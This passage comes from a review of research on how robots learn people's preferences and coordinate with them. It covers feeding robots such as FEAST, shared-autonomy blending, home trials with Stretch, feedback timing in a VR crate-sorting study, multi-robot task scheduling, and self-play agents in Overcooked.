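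Newer work focuses on how fast an agent can readjust. *CooT* (2025) tests a software agent in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. After a few rounds, the researchers replace its partner with one that has different preferences, such as strongly disliking picking up dishes. The agent needed 3.7 rounds on average, and never more than six, to score as well as it normally does with the new partner. But these partners were simulated, and each had fixed preferences. Adapting to a partner whose habits change in response to the agent would be harder.

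### How closely learning follows teaching

Two robots can learn equally well from the same person and still differ in when they learn. One might update after every correction and another overnight. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale for this difference, which they call coupling. The feeding examples are new here:

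| Coupling | When the robot learns | A feeding robot might |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Say "thank you" for a correction and change nothing |
| Singular | Once, after the teaching is over | Retrain overnight on the day's meals |
| Iterative | At intervals during the session | Update after each course |
| Step | Continuously | Update with every movement of her head |

Many systems make some updates immediately and others later. A robot may adjust its grip in real time but wait until the end of the day to revise its map of the building.

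Dallas and colleagues place each system on the scale twice, once by when it learns and once by when the teacher can see that it has learned. These times often differ because the teacher notices nothing until the behaviour changes. In the earlier example, the waiting fork moved back only once the weight on distance passed 0.1. If each complaint adds 0.03 to the weight, the first three change nothing the diner can see, and the fourth moves the fork back all at once. By then she may have given up. A robot that acknowledged the first complaint and said it was still learning would have given her a reason to continue.

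Dallas and colleagues examined how coupling affects teaching by analysing the 20 papers that met their criteria, out of 195 cited in a survey of interactive robot learning.

People adapted even to robots that learned nothing. Some of these robots followed a script but moved their gaze as if they were paying attention. The people teaching them exaggerated their own movements, adjusted their timing and changed their demonstrations, but this didn't affect what the robots did later.

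When a robot learned only after all the demonstrations had been collected, teachers tended to give it similar and overly safe ones, because they couldn't see what was missing. In a study by Hou and colleagues, such a robot took longer to train and was more tiring to teach than versions that learned along the way and asked for the examples they needed.

Another of Hou and colleagues' experiments shows that a robot can change how people teach it just by appearing to learn during the teaching. Both robots in the experiment learned only after the teaching had ended, but one moved to a new position between demonstrations. People who taught the moving robot thought variety in their demonstrations mattered more, and the robot performed better as a result.

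Dennler and colleagues' study of handovers and gestures shows the opposite mismatch. The robot that people rated least adaptive was learning in every round.

Designers of hybrid systems have to decide how much of the learning to show people. If people first give demonstrations and then answer questions, they can see that the robot learns in two ways, but answering the questions takes effort. Dallas and colleagues also describe a system that made fast updates during the interaction and slow ones afterwards, which teachers experienced as a single process. Hiding the slow updates spared teachers work but left them knowing less about how the robot learned.

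None of the 20 papers described a robot that relied on continuous learning alone. The closest systems combined continuous learning with occasional requests for feedback. Dallas and colleagues conclude from these systems that the timing of people's input matters more than its amount.

That conclusion is plausible but rests on three studies that also differed in other ways. Dallas and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say that it is not a systematic review. Several of their other findings depend on two to four papers each, and they did not run an experiment that varied only the coupling. The double placement is probably the most useful part for a designer, because it lets a study measure whether the person knows what the robot has learned.

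### When people should give feedback: the German Aerospace Center study

The German Aerospace Center preprint *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a robot turns people's feedback into rewards and learns by trial and error to increase those rewards. It then tests a question of timing by comparing feedback that people initiate with feedback that the system prompts.

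The review included only studies with real participants that measured effects on both the robot and the person. A search of the Scopus database for 2020 to 2025 found 199 records, of which 20 qualified. Ten of the 20 had fewer than 25 participants. Researchers usually measured satisfaction, mental load and the amount of feedback. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt.

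Coroiu and colleagues name three limits of their review. Terminology in the field is unsettled, so their search terms may have missed relevant work. They searched only one database. They also required measurements in both directions, which excluded one-way studies whose methods might also be useful.

#### Sorting crates next to a robot

The experiment took place in a virtual reality workshop. A humanoid robot brought crates to the participant, who sorted them by colour. The robot then carried the crates to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots on the way. All the robots stopped if they came within a metre of someone, so collisions were impossible. From time to time, participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

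One group could press a button to open the question at any time, while for the other it appeared automatically after every third crate that went to the conveyor belt. Of the 48 people who finished, the researchers excluded four who had given no feedback, leaving 23 who started their own feedback and 21 whom the system prompted. Afterwards, everyone completed questionnaires about how safe they had felt, how demanding the work had been and how much control they had.

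| | Prompted | Self-started |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Average share of thumbs up | 93% | 78% |

Prompted people gave nearly twice as much feedback as those who gave it on their own initiative, but almost all of it was positive. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 thumbs down per prompted person and 1.2 per unprompted person.

Their feedback also matched their sense of safety more closely. In the prompted group, how safe people felt was hardly related to how often they gave a thumbs up. In the other group, each additional unit of perceived safety, on the study's normalised scale, was associated with nearly triple the odds of a thumbs up. The estimated difference between the two relationships was 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. Given the study's model and data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range,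 so a difference is likely but its size is very uncertain.

The study found no credible difference in mental load (estimate −0.15, interval −0.78 to 0.48). The interval is wide enough to allow a real difference in either direction, so this result doesn't establish that prompts add no mental load.

Coroiu and colleagues attribute the result to timing. People who choose when to give feedback can react right after the robot comes too close, while a prompt may arrive after the scare has passed and the last few seconds have gone well. That may be right, but the study measured how safe people felt with a single questionnaire at the end. People who felt less safe overall gave more thumbs down, but the questionnaire can't show whether they did so at the moments that frightened them. More direct evidence comes from comparing each answer with the robot's closest approach in the five seconds before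 it. The difference between the groups in that relationship was weak, at 0.16 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35.

The researchers name two problems with the prompted condition. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a positive answer. Its wording may have done the same, because the safety stop always kept the distance technically "sufficient", even when it felt too small. A prompt at another moment, or a question about how the approach had felt, might have produced more informative answers.

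The researchers also describe the experiment as exploratory. They recruited participants at two of their own institute's sites, and they expect feedback to work differently in a physical workplace, where people would have to turn from the task to a screen. The exclusions point to another difficulty, since a robot at home that waits for people to give feedback will learn nothing from those who never do.

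The experiment also left the loop open. The game engine handled the robot's navigation, and the researchers report no training on the answers, so the experiment had no coupling on Dallas and colleagues' scale. A participant who gave a thumbs down would have seen the robot come just as close the next time. In a closed loop, the robot might have kept its distance. Seeing this, she might have been more willing to complain again, or been satisfied and stopped giving feedback.

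## Who decides: control, autonomy and use at home

Many people care whether they or a robot chooses each bite they eat, even if the robot knows their tastes well enough to always choose the bite they would have picked. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, quote a man with quadriplegia who helped them design a feeding robot. For a long time he would let only his mother feed him. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge."

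A person can have a say in how something is done without getting the result she prefers, or the reverse. For example, a diner who steers the fork herself makes every decision but may still drop the potato.

A diner might not welcome a robot that guesses her preferences, even if it always guessed right. She couldn't know that the next guess would be right, so she would have to keep watching. She may also enjoy choosing. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed a care recipient who disliked the idea of pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen, because the wait would feel like a loss of control.

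A person's preferences include who does which part of a task. If she wants to choose that herself, a robot that had inferred all her preferences would let her. But if it later inferred that she had lost interest in choosing, it would start choosing for her again. A pause button that always works gives her a say that doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of her preferences.

### Blending the person's command with the robot's

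The simplest form of shared autonomy, called blending, takes a weighted average of what the person and the robot each want to do:

$$\text{action} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{person's command} + \alpha\cdot\text{robot's action}$$

Here α (alpha) is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. (In the last section, the letter stood for a person's willingness to switch.) A designer can fix α in advance or let it rise with the robot's confidence about what the person is trying to do.

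Suppose a man uses a joystick to move a robot arm towards one of two cups, with tea on the left and coffee on the right. He usually has coffee, so the robot is 80% confident that he wants the cup on the right, and it sets α to 0.8. Today he wants tea. He pushes the stick fully to the left, which asks for 10 centimetres a second in that direction, while the robot wants to go right at the same speed. Counting movement to the right as positive, the result is

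$$0.2\times(-10) + 0.8\times 10 = +6$$

The arm moves towards the coffee at 6 centimetres a second, and he cannot push harder. When he and the robot command the same speed, the robot's command prevails whenever α is above one half.

The robot can recover if it treats the joystick as evidence. Suppose each second of pushing left is three times as likely if he wants tea, and the robot updates its belief once a second. It then sets α to its confidence in whichever cup now seems more likely. The table shows how long the arm keeps going the wrong way:

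| Initial confidence in coffee | Time in the wrong direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 seconds | 7 cm |
| 95% | 3 seconds | 20 cm |
| 99% | 5 seconds | 34 cm |
| 100% | Until it reaches the coffee | The whole way |

A designer could prevent this by capping α at 0.4. The man could then always move the arm his way by pushing the stick as far as it goes, though at only 2 centimetres a second when the robot disagreed. But if he is too weak to push it that far and can command only 3 centimetres a second, the blend is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 10 = +2.2, and the arm heads for the coffee again. The people who most need help are therefore the easiest for the robot to override, unless the designer rescales the joystick so that each person's furthest push counts as full speed.

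Blending can also start too late. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a version in which the robot gives no help until its confidence passes a threshold. This keeps the robot from acting on weak guesses, but not from acting on a confident guess that is wrong. The paper compares this version with a method that assists throughout the movement. That method can help early because some movements suit every likely goal, such as raising the arm when both cups are on a shelf.

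### How much autonomy do people want?

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues asked ten people with limited mobility to try a robot arm that fed them pieces of fruit. In the low-autonomy version, the person chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, how it should present the bite and when it should approach. Three other versions each automated one of these choices.

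Ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, but with ten people, that doesn't show the versions were equally good. The design also favoured low autonomy, because the researchers deliberately added errors to some of the automated trials but tuned the robot so that a person's own choices would work.

Even the low-autonomy robot planned and carried out every movement, which saved a great deal of work. One participant who had steered a robot arm entirely by hand said it took about 45 minutes to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth that way. The average trial in the study took 1.5 minutes.

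The six participants with more severe limitations gave significantly higher scores on the questions about autonomy, which covered control, effort and willingness to use the robot every day. The effect of impairment did not depend significantly on which version they used. These participants seem to have liked the robot more than the others did regardless of version, so their scores don't show that they wanted it to decide more.

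One man wanted to give a single command and control the speed, leaving everything else to the robot. Another preferred automation but thought the robot should ask him how to proceed if something went wrong. On average, participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time.

People may be less forgiving of a robot's mistakes than of their own. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) summarises earlier work in which patients preferred to control a robot manually, although this took more effort and was not significantly faster. Their satisfaction hardly depended on performance when they were in control, but was very sensitive to errors in automatic mode. The sample was small, but if the pattern is general, automating a step makes people happier only if the robot does it considerably better than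 they do.

#### Whose program is it?

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked how much control people would feel they had over four kinds of household robot. The table shows the differences implied by their statistical model, on a five-point scale and with other factors equal:

| Robot | Change in sense of control |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 0 (baseline) |
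| It learns from the user's demonstrations | −0.87 |
| It runs the manufacturer's program | −1.88 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | −2.00 |

Third-party involvement reduced participants' sense of control more than the robot's autonomy did. This matters for services such as NEO's expert sessions, in which an employee steers the robot. Participants also wanted more control when the stakes were higher, such as when a robot prepares a snack for a child with allergies.

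The result for the second robot is encouraging for machines that learn, but the description that participants read combined several features: the robot would follow their preferences, learn only from what they chose to show it, and let them take over with a controller. A robot that learned by watching them might have scored much worse. The 21 participants were also only imagining these robots. All were under 35, and the survey was not about people who need physical help. UW CREATE (2024), a centre at the University of Washington, describes a study of remote-control interfaces in which people with and without motor impairments had significantly different preferences.

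### Ten meals with a feeding robot

Nanavati and colleagues tested their feeding robot with six people with motor impairments, each of whom ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. The median time per bite ranged from 1 minute to almost 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Researchers had to step in 24 times over the six meals, for example to move a plate or restart the software.

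One of the six, a 43-year-old co-author of the study, then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. He set his preferences in a menu, choosing how far from his mouth the fork stopped, how fast it moved near his face, where the arm waited, and whether the robot continued automatically or waited for his command. The robot learned which of seven fork movements to use for each food, but this helped it pick up the food rather than learn how he liked to eat.

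The robot had problems in his home that it hadn't had on campus. In some light it couldn't locate his face reliably, and he did not want it approaching his eyes by itself. When it mistook reflections on his forehead for a face, a caregiver put a cap on him. When nothing else worked, he steered the arm himself. Steering took many commands at first, so he used the menu in a way the researchers had not foreseen, changing the arm's waiting position until turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth.

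In six of the ten meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth without him steering it. He still found it "weirdly empowering" to eat this way, even if a meal took three times as long. A caregiver would have done better by the usual measures of speed and accuracy, so his satisfaction seems to have come largely from having a say in how he ate.

He did not want to control everything, though. When the researchers showed him how the robot represents nearby obstacles and discussed ways he could adjust this, he told them to automate it.

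He had hoped to eat while working, but he had to pay attention to the robot and couldn't dictate text while chewing. By the end of the week he had decided that food deserved his attention. He may have discovered something about what he likes, or he may have adjusted his wishes to what the robot could do.

His future use of the robot also depends on his caregivers. He said that if setup takes too long, they will offer to feed him themselves, and that he would find this reasonable.

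### FEAST: changing the robot by asking

Jenamani and colleagues first asked 21 care recipients what they would want to change about a feeding robot, and collected 46 types of request. By their own count, Nanavati and colleagues' system could handle 17 of these and FEAST can handle 36. FEAST can handle more mainly because its users can type or say what they want instead of searching a menu.

In response to the request, a language model changes a setting, such as lowering the speed, or adds one of three steps to the robot's routine: a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from the table. The software rejects any value outside the range the designers consider safe. FEAST then reports the changes to the user in plain language.

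In January 2025, two people tried the system in their own homes over five days, eating three test meals each. One asked the robot to retreat after every bite because it was blocking the view of a dinner companion. The other created a new command, holding the mouth open for a long time, so that talking would not bring the fork forward. Both felt they had more control with the robot than with their caregivers.

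In one case, a user asked to signal the end of each sip by pressing a button, but the language model applied the change to the fork and the wiping cloth as well. Because FEAST reported this, the user noticed, asked it several questions about the settings, and reworded the request. A robot that had silently inferred the same wrong rule from the user's behaviour would have been harder to correct.

The robot succeeded in 89% of its attempts to pick up food and 93% of its attempts to transfer it. Researchers still had to intervene 18 times in six meals, mostly because of faults in the hardware and the web interface, and also answered 20 questions. Both users were co-authors who had worked on FEAST since 2022, so newcomers would probably need more help.

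FEAST's users set nearly everything themselves, except for gestures, which the system learns from a few examples that the user deliberately records. Jenamani and colleagues leave long-term preference learning to future work, but the home study shows where it might help. One user wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges than on the chicken. FEAST had a single setting for dipping, so the user had to keep changing it between bites.

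### Stretch in Henry Evans's home

Stretch is a wheeled robot with a telescopic arm and a simple gripper, made by the Californian company Hello Robot. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and does not speak, has tested several versions at home. The University of Illinois describes a stay of a couple of weeks in the summer of 2021. *Independence in the Home* (2023) describes a seven-day test of a device that turns head movements into commands, with and without a shared-control method called Driver Assistance. Two Carnegie Mellon University students lived with the Evans family for that week, according to the university's *SCS Researchers Learn Much From In-Home Test of Adaptive Robot Interface*.

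*Robots for Humanity* (Ranganeni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports three further one-week sessions. Evans operated Stretch for personal care, chores and social activities, with support from an occupational therapist. He told the researchers what he wanted, and they revised the interface. The robot did not learn his preferences, so people did the adapting that other projects try to automate.

These visits show that one experienced user can do useful things with a robot he controls, but they don't measure how often the robot fails. Evans gives some indication in Robotics Center (2026), where he says that he and his caregivers have tested robots at home for about 15 years and that the emergency stop "gets used surprisingly often". When someone presses the stop, a wheeled robot freezes in place, whereas a robot on two legs might fall.

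A newer study also keeps the user in charge. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports a 12-day home trial in which one person controlled a mobile robot through a sleeve that detects faint muscle signals. Shared autonomy helped with the movements, and the user switched the sleeve on and off with voice commands. Tasks took less time and felt less demanding when the user repeated them. Practice could explain much of this, because the trial had only one participant and no comparison group.

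People can also buy a Stretch and have it adapted to them. In Hello Robot's *People Stories / Keith*, an owner with a physical disability says that an occupational therapist and an interaction specialist from the company made the robot work with his voice and abilities. This is a company's account of a satisfied customer, but it shows how much time experts can spend on options that the user nominally sets.

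### A robot that takes the initiative in Durham

Brian and Brenda Marquis of Durham, New Hampshire, have a Stretch 4, the version Hello Robot launched in May 2026, from a University of New Hampshire laboratory. Brian has dementia and a brain injury. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), the robot rolls into the living room several times a day, asks whether he wants to exercise, and plays a workout video if he says yes. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

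The robot in the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* follows a programmed care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, and nothing in the article suggests that it learns the man's preferences. It reminds him about his medicine and evening routine, and starts prompting him to wash only after he enters the bathroom. His partner, Brenda, can now go shopping or play mahjong while the robot looks after him. The article gives no length for the trial and mentions no failures, so the couple's satisfaction is the main evidence.

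A robot that waited for commands would be useless to Brian, because he forgets what he needs to ask for. He says the reminders almost set him free. A robot that takes the initiative can therefore give a person more control over their life as a whole, provided they can still answer "no". The protocol on the wall also helps, because Brenda can read what the robot will do and object.

### Learned preferences or settings?

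Setting everything by hand takes effort, especially when the user has other things to do. At a social meal, one of FEAST's two users set the robot to wait 100 seconds before the next bite, then kept watching the countdown during the conversation. Both users often forgot which settings they had chosen. Automatic learning could spare people some of this work.

*WAFFLE* (2025) offers some support. Its robot uses wearable sensors to estimate when the diner has finished chewing. All 15 people who ate alone found its timing appropriate, compared with 8 for a robot that brought food at fixed intervals. But all 15 also accepted a robot that waited for them to open their mouths. When people ate with others, 13 were satisfied with the wearables, 13 with the fixed interval and 11 with the open-mouth signal. The two-person difference between the wearables and the open-mouth signal is weak evidence that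 the extra sensors are worth wearing.

*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a feeding robot has to fit the flow of the conversation as well as the diner's physical needs. This timing is hard to specify in a settings menu because the right moment for a bite changes from one sentence to the next.

Settings work better than learning when a wrong guess would frighten the user, because she can change the robot's behavior directly, without having to give it enough evidence to override what it learned earlier. In these home studies, no learning method has yet replaced the settings menu for preferences about distance or speed near the face.

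A robot could also learn a setting and propose it. One of FEAST's users suggested something similar, where the user would describe the dining situation and the system would offer suitable initial settings to refine. This keeps the convenience of learning and gives the user a say, but the robot has to ask one more question.

By default, the feeding robot FEAST picks up the bite it has chosen if the user presses nothing for ten seconds. This is convenient for someone with a free hand. But Nanavati and colleagues observed that people who control a device by voice or with a mouth joystick can't use it while chewing, so they may fail to respond only because their mouths are full.

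#### What the robot has to see

Learning by observation also reduces privacy. A diner can set the fork's distance with one number, while a camera taking 30 pictures a second over a 12-hour day would collect about 1.3 million images. Most would have nothing to do with the fork, and some would show caregivers and visitors who never agreed to help teach the robot.

The robot's cameras stay on when its learning is turned off, because it needs them to move safely. The Robot Report explains that Stretch 4 has two laser scanners and several cameras, partly to detect a child or a pet behind it. The robot in Durham combines its cameras with sensors around the home to work out who is in which room, so it can tell when Brian goes into the bathroom even without learned preferences.

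Avoiding a child and learning a habit differ mainly in what the robot has to keep. It can discard each image within seconds and still avoid the child, but to learn a habit it has to store something for days, although that could be a few weights instead of the video. The designer can decide what the robot stores separately from which sensors it has, and the owner should be able to see and delete what it has stored.

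Settings don't guarantee privacy either. FEAST interprets requests with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, so a user's spoken requests leave the house. To explain its behaviour, FEAST also gives a language model a log that includes what is on the plate and where the user's head is. Asking what the robot is doing may therefore require a user to share more about herself.

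## Coordinating several robots and people

Most of the robots described so far worked with one person at a time. But Tau's cleaning service usually sends two humanoids to a home, and the Stretch in Durham works in a couple's home. In homes like these, a robot that has learned each person's preferences still has to fit its work around what the other robots and people are doing.

*Coordination* means arranging the actions of several people or robots so that they help each other more than they get in the way. It involves dividing the tasks, timing them, sharing the space, and predicting what the others will do. A team can manage some of these and fail at the rest. For example, two robots may divide the tasks so that one washes and the other fetches, but then block each other in the doorway.

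### Dividing three kitchen jobs

Suppose a woman and two robots, A and B, have three jobs to do before dinner, and each takes one. The jobs are chopping onions, fetching plates from another room and washing salad. The table shows how many minutes each of them needs (the numbers are invented):

| | Chop | Fetch | Wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot A | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Robot B | 7 | 4 | 4 |

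There are six ways to hand out the jobs:

| Who chops | Who fetches | Who washes | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | A | B | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 |
| Woman | B | A | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 |
| B | A | Woman | 7 + 2 + 3 = 12 |
| A | B | Woman | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 |
| A | Woman | B | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| B | Woman | A | 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 |

The woman is faster than the robots at both chopping and washing. She should chop, because the robots are much slower at chopping, but robot B is only a minute slower at washing.

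Now suppose she dislikes chopping as much as she would dislike *d* extra minutes of work. Both plans in which she chops then count as *d* minutes longer, so the better one counts as 8 + *d* minutes, compared with 12 for the best plan in which she doesn't chop. If *d* is above 4, she should wash, A should fetch and B should chop.

That threshold depends on the designer's choice to count a robot's minute as equal to hers. If a robot's minute counts for only a tenth of hers, the two plans total 2.6 + *d* and 3.9, and the robots should take over the chopping once *d* is above 1.3. When the designer values everyone's time equally, *d* has to be three times as high before the robots should take over.

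The totals also don't measure how long the work takes from start to finish. If all three start at once, the first plan takes 4 minutes and the plan with B chopping takes 7. If she is hungry but wants to avoid chopping, A should chop, because then everyone finishes within 6 minutes.

### Planners, auctions and joint training

When each worker gets only one job, a computer can quickly find the best way to divide the jobs, even for a large team. Finding the best division becomes much harder when jobs have deadlines and workers share tools or stations. This scheduling problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

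In central planning, one program makes all the assignments. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) used a central scheduler called Tercio. It needs the location of every job, the timing rules, and the shortest, longest and expected time each worker takes. It then signals the workers when to start each job, and they report when they start and finish. If a job overruns its limits, Tercio makes a new schedule.

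In an auction, no program needs information about everyone's abilities. Each robot estimates how long a job would take it and bids that time, and the lowest bidder gets the job. But an auction that assigns one job at a time can miss the best plan. In the kitchen example, suppose a program bids on the woman's behalf and washing comes up first. She wins it with 3 minutes, then A wins the chopping with 6, and B has to fetch. The total is 13 minutes instead of 8. Only three of the six orders for auctioning the jobs lead to the best plan. Letting bidders revise their bids can fix this, but it takes more messages.

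Robots can also practise together in simulation until each has a policy that fits the others'. They may then not need to exchange messages, because each one has learned what its partners do in each situation.

| Method | What it must know | What the team must communicate | The trouble with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planning | Everyone's abilities and locations, and the rules of the task | Instructions and progress reports | They may not follow instructions |
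| Auction | Each robot knows its own costs | Bids and results | They won't bid for every plate |
| Joint training | How partners behaved in training | Possibly nothing | They behave differently from those partners |

Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, explains that people are hard to include in planning for several robots because the planners work by optimisation, which the uncertainty of human behaviour disrupts. He proposes that the robot keep an explicit model of what each teammate believes about the task and communicate when those beliefs diverge. For example, it could show its plan in the room through a headset.

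### Do people want a schedule that follows their preferences?

*Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences* (Gombolay, Huang and Shah, 2015) describes an early experiment on this question, in which 17 people each assembled Lego kits with a mobile robot and a human assistant, who was one of the experimenters. Each team had to fetch and build eight kits. The robot could only fetch, while the participant and the assistant could do both. There were about 1.7 million ways to assign these tasks, not counting the order in which they were done.

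Participants said whether they preferred fetching or building, and most preferred building. Each then worked under three schedules of roughly equal length. One gave them at most one job of the kind they didn't prefer, one ignored their preference, and one gave them at most one job of the kind they preferred.

At the end, participants said they would rather work again with a robot that scheduled them for the jobs they preferred than with one that didn't know their preferences. They liked a robot that scheduled against their preferences least. These differences were highly significant, but the questions described each kind of robot in words, so the answers show that people like the idea of having their preferences followed. Higher ratings for the session in which the robot followed them would have been stronger evidence.

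The ratings after each session were less clear. When the robot had followed their preference, participants agreed more strongly that it failed to understand what they were trying to do than when it had gone against their preference. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). With 21 questions and three pairs of schedules to compare, chance alone could produce about three such results.

A plausible explanation is that participants resented standing around more than they resented fetching. The assistant was usually faster at building than they were, so the efficient plan had them fetch. Participants had an average of 448 seconds of work when the robot went against their preferences, compared with 373 when it followed those preferences and 345 when it ignored them.

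The 2017 article tested this with 18 more people. The robot gave them either the usual amount of work or half of it, and either all of the kind they preferred or all of the other kind. The length of the schedule stayed about the same. People responded better to preferred work and to more work. The article's table shows significant effects of workload on 12 questions and of preference on 10, although its text reverses these numbers. When people had plenty of work they liked, they also felt more strongly that the team had been as fast as possible, although it had been no faster.

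A robot that takes over every disliked job may therefore leave someone feeling useless. In a related experiment, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues found that people were more likely to give themselves a disproportionate share of the work when a robot was on the team than when all their teammates were human. But the participants were mostly young adults from a university. Gombolay and colleagues note that people with chronic fatigue, who would include many users of assistive robots, might welcome idle time.

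Who makes the schedule also affects how well people know what their teammates are doing. In a third experiment, the researchers stopped the team after about 200 seconds and asked 20 participants what each teammate was doing. The average error score was 2.13 when the robot had planned everything and 0.67 when participants had picked their own jobs and the robot had divided up the rest. Someone who may have to step in when a robot fails therefore has a practical reason to keep doing part of the planning.

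### Letting the person choose first

All these schedules treat the time each worker needs as known, but a robot new to a household doesn't know how fast anyone chops. *Coordinating Human-Robot Teams with Dynamic and Stochastic Task Proficiencies* (Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020) addresses scheduling when these times vary unpredictably and change over time. A scheduler that doesn't know the times sometimes has to give a person an unfamiliar job just to learn how long it takes them.

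People also find it hard to state their preferences about a whole schedule in advance. In *Preference Elicitation and Incorporation for Human-Robot Task Scheduling*, Dhanaraj, Jeon and colleagues generate a range of schedules and select some to show the person. Other robots learn in a similar way from comparisons of movements.

The designer can put the answer into the plan by adding the preference to the score, as with *d* in the kitchen example, or by setting a limit, such as "no more than one chopping job". Gombolay and colleagues chose a limit because they had difficulty tuning the weight for different participants. A limit is easier to set, but it applies however mild the preference is. If a woman's dislike of chopping were equivalent to only one minute of work, the limit would still give the team four extra minutes of work.

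A robot can coordinate with a person without assigning her any jobs. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, the study in which people divided the work by voice, the person does whatever she likes and the robot chooses its own jobs to fit around what she is doing. It multiplies several costs for each job and picks the job with the lowest product above zero. The product is zero, which rules the job out, if someone has finished the job, if the robot can't do it, or if it would interfere with the object she is handling.

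Suppose the plates are half a metre from her hand and the glasses are two metres away. The robot's cost for a job is 1 divided by the distance, scaled so that the highest is 1. The plates have a cost of 1 and the glasses 0.25, so the robot takes the glasses and leaves her the plates, which are within easy reach. If she says she'll do the glasses, a language model multiplies their cost by 100, raising it to 25, and the robot takes the plates.

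The same formula could make the robot correct her too readily. If she does a job in a way that doesn't match the robot's reference, the robot multiplies the job's cost by a thousandth so that it can fix the mistake at once. Even if she has asked to do that job herself, this factor and the one for her request multiply to 0.1, so the robot will often put the job ahead of an ordinary one. If she stacked the bowls upside down on purpose, the robot may turn them over.

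### Timing and shared space

A good division of work can still put two workers in the same spot. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) describes a scheduler that learns how much a person and a robot slow or help each other when they do particular jobs at the same time. In the experiments, the work took less time on average with this scheduler, and the person and robot were less likely to come very close to each other. Users also preferred it and noticed fewer interruptions of the robot. But it plans before the work starts, so it can't yet adjust when someone does something unexpected.

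In the kitchen example, suppose the woman chops right beside the sink where B washes, and both work at half speed while they share the counter. She finishes after 4 minutes. B still has 2 minutes of washing left and finishes after 6. If B waits until she is done, she finishes after 2 minutes and B still finishes after 6. Waiting gets her out of the kitchen sooner without delaying the team.

Robot arms that work close together also have to plan their paths jointly. The survey *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025) describes a benchmark, MRMG-Planning, in which the planning problem changes partway through. When one robot hands an object to another, the set of possible paths changes for both robots.

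Robots can follow such a plan exactly, but people may not. Luebbers studied people who ignored a robot's claim to part of a shared workspace, although they could see the claimed area through a headset. A robot should therefore treat its zone as a prediction about where people will be, and still watch for hands entering it.

### Why agents that practise with copies of themselves fail with people

Programs trained by *self-play*, in which a program practises against copies of itself, have beaten experts at Go and StarCraft. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why self-play works worse for training a program to cooperate with people.

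In a competitive game, a program that expects a perfect opponent does no worse when the opponent makes a mistake. In one example, it chooses a move that guarantees at least 3 points and gets 7 because the human plays badly. In a cooperative game, where both players get the same score, a program that expects a perfect partner picks the move that could earn 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

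Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks try to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, put the soup in a dish and serve it. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with a simulated person. They had learned habits suited to a partner with the same training. In one kitchen with two pots, the agent used only the top one and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent always tried to go round in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

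The researchers also trained an agent with a simple imitation of human players, based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then played with one agent each. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than the others. It did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best rival in the other two.

The difference was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned how to work with the inflexible agents. When people adapt, the score improves, but someone with limited strength or poor balance may not be able to step aside every time a robot keeps to its route.

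### Training for unfamiliar partners

Recording enough games in every home is impractical, so later work has tried to train agents to work well with partners they have never met, which is called *zero-shot coordination*. One method, fictitious co-play, first trains many partners separately and saves copies of them from early, middle and late in training. The agent then practises with all the copies, including the unskilled early ones.

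Training partners that vary in this way can still fail to reflect people's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Onion soup takes fewer moves, so every training partner has learned to make it, even if they take different routes around the kitchen. The agent has never seen anyone choose tomatoes, so it spoils the player's soup. The paper solves this by adding training partners whose preferences lower the score.

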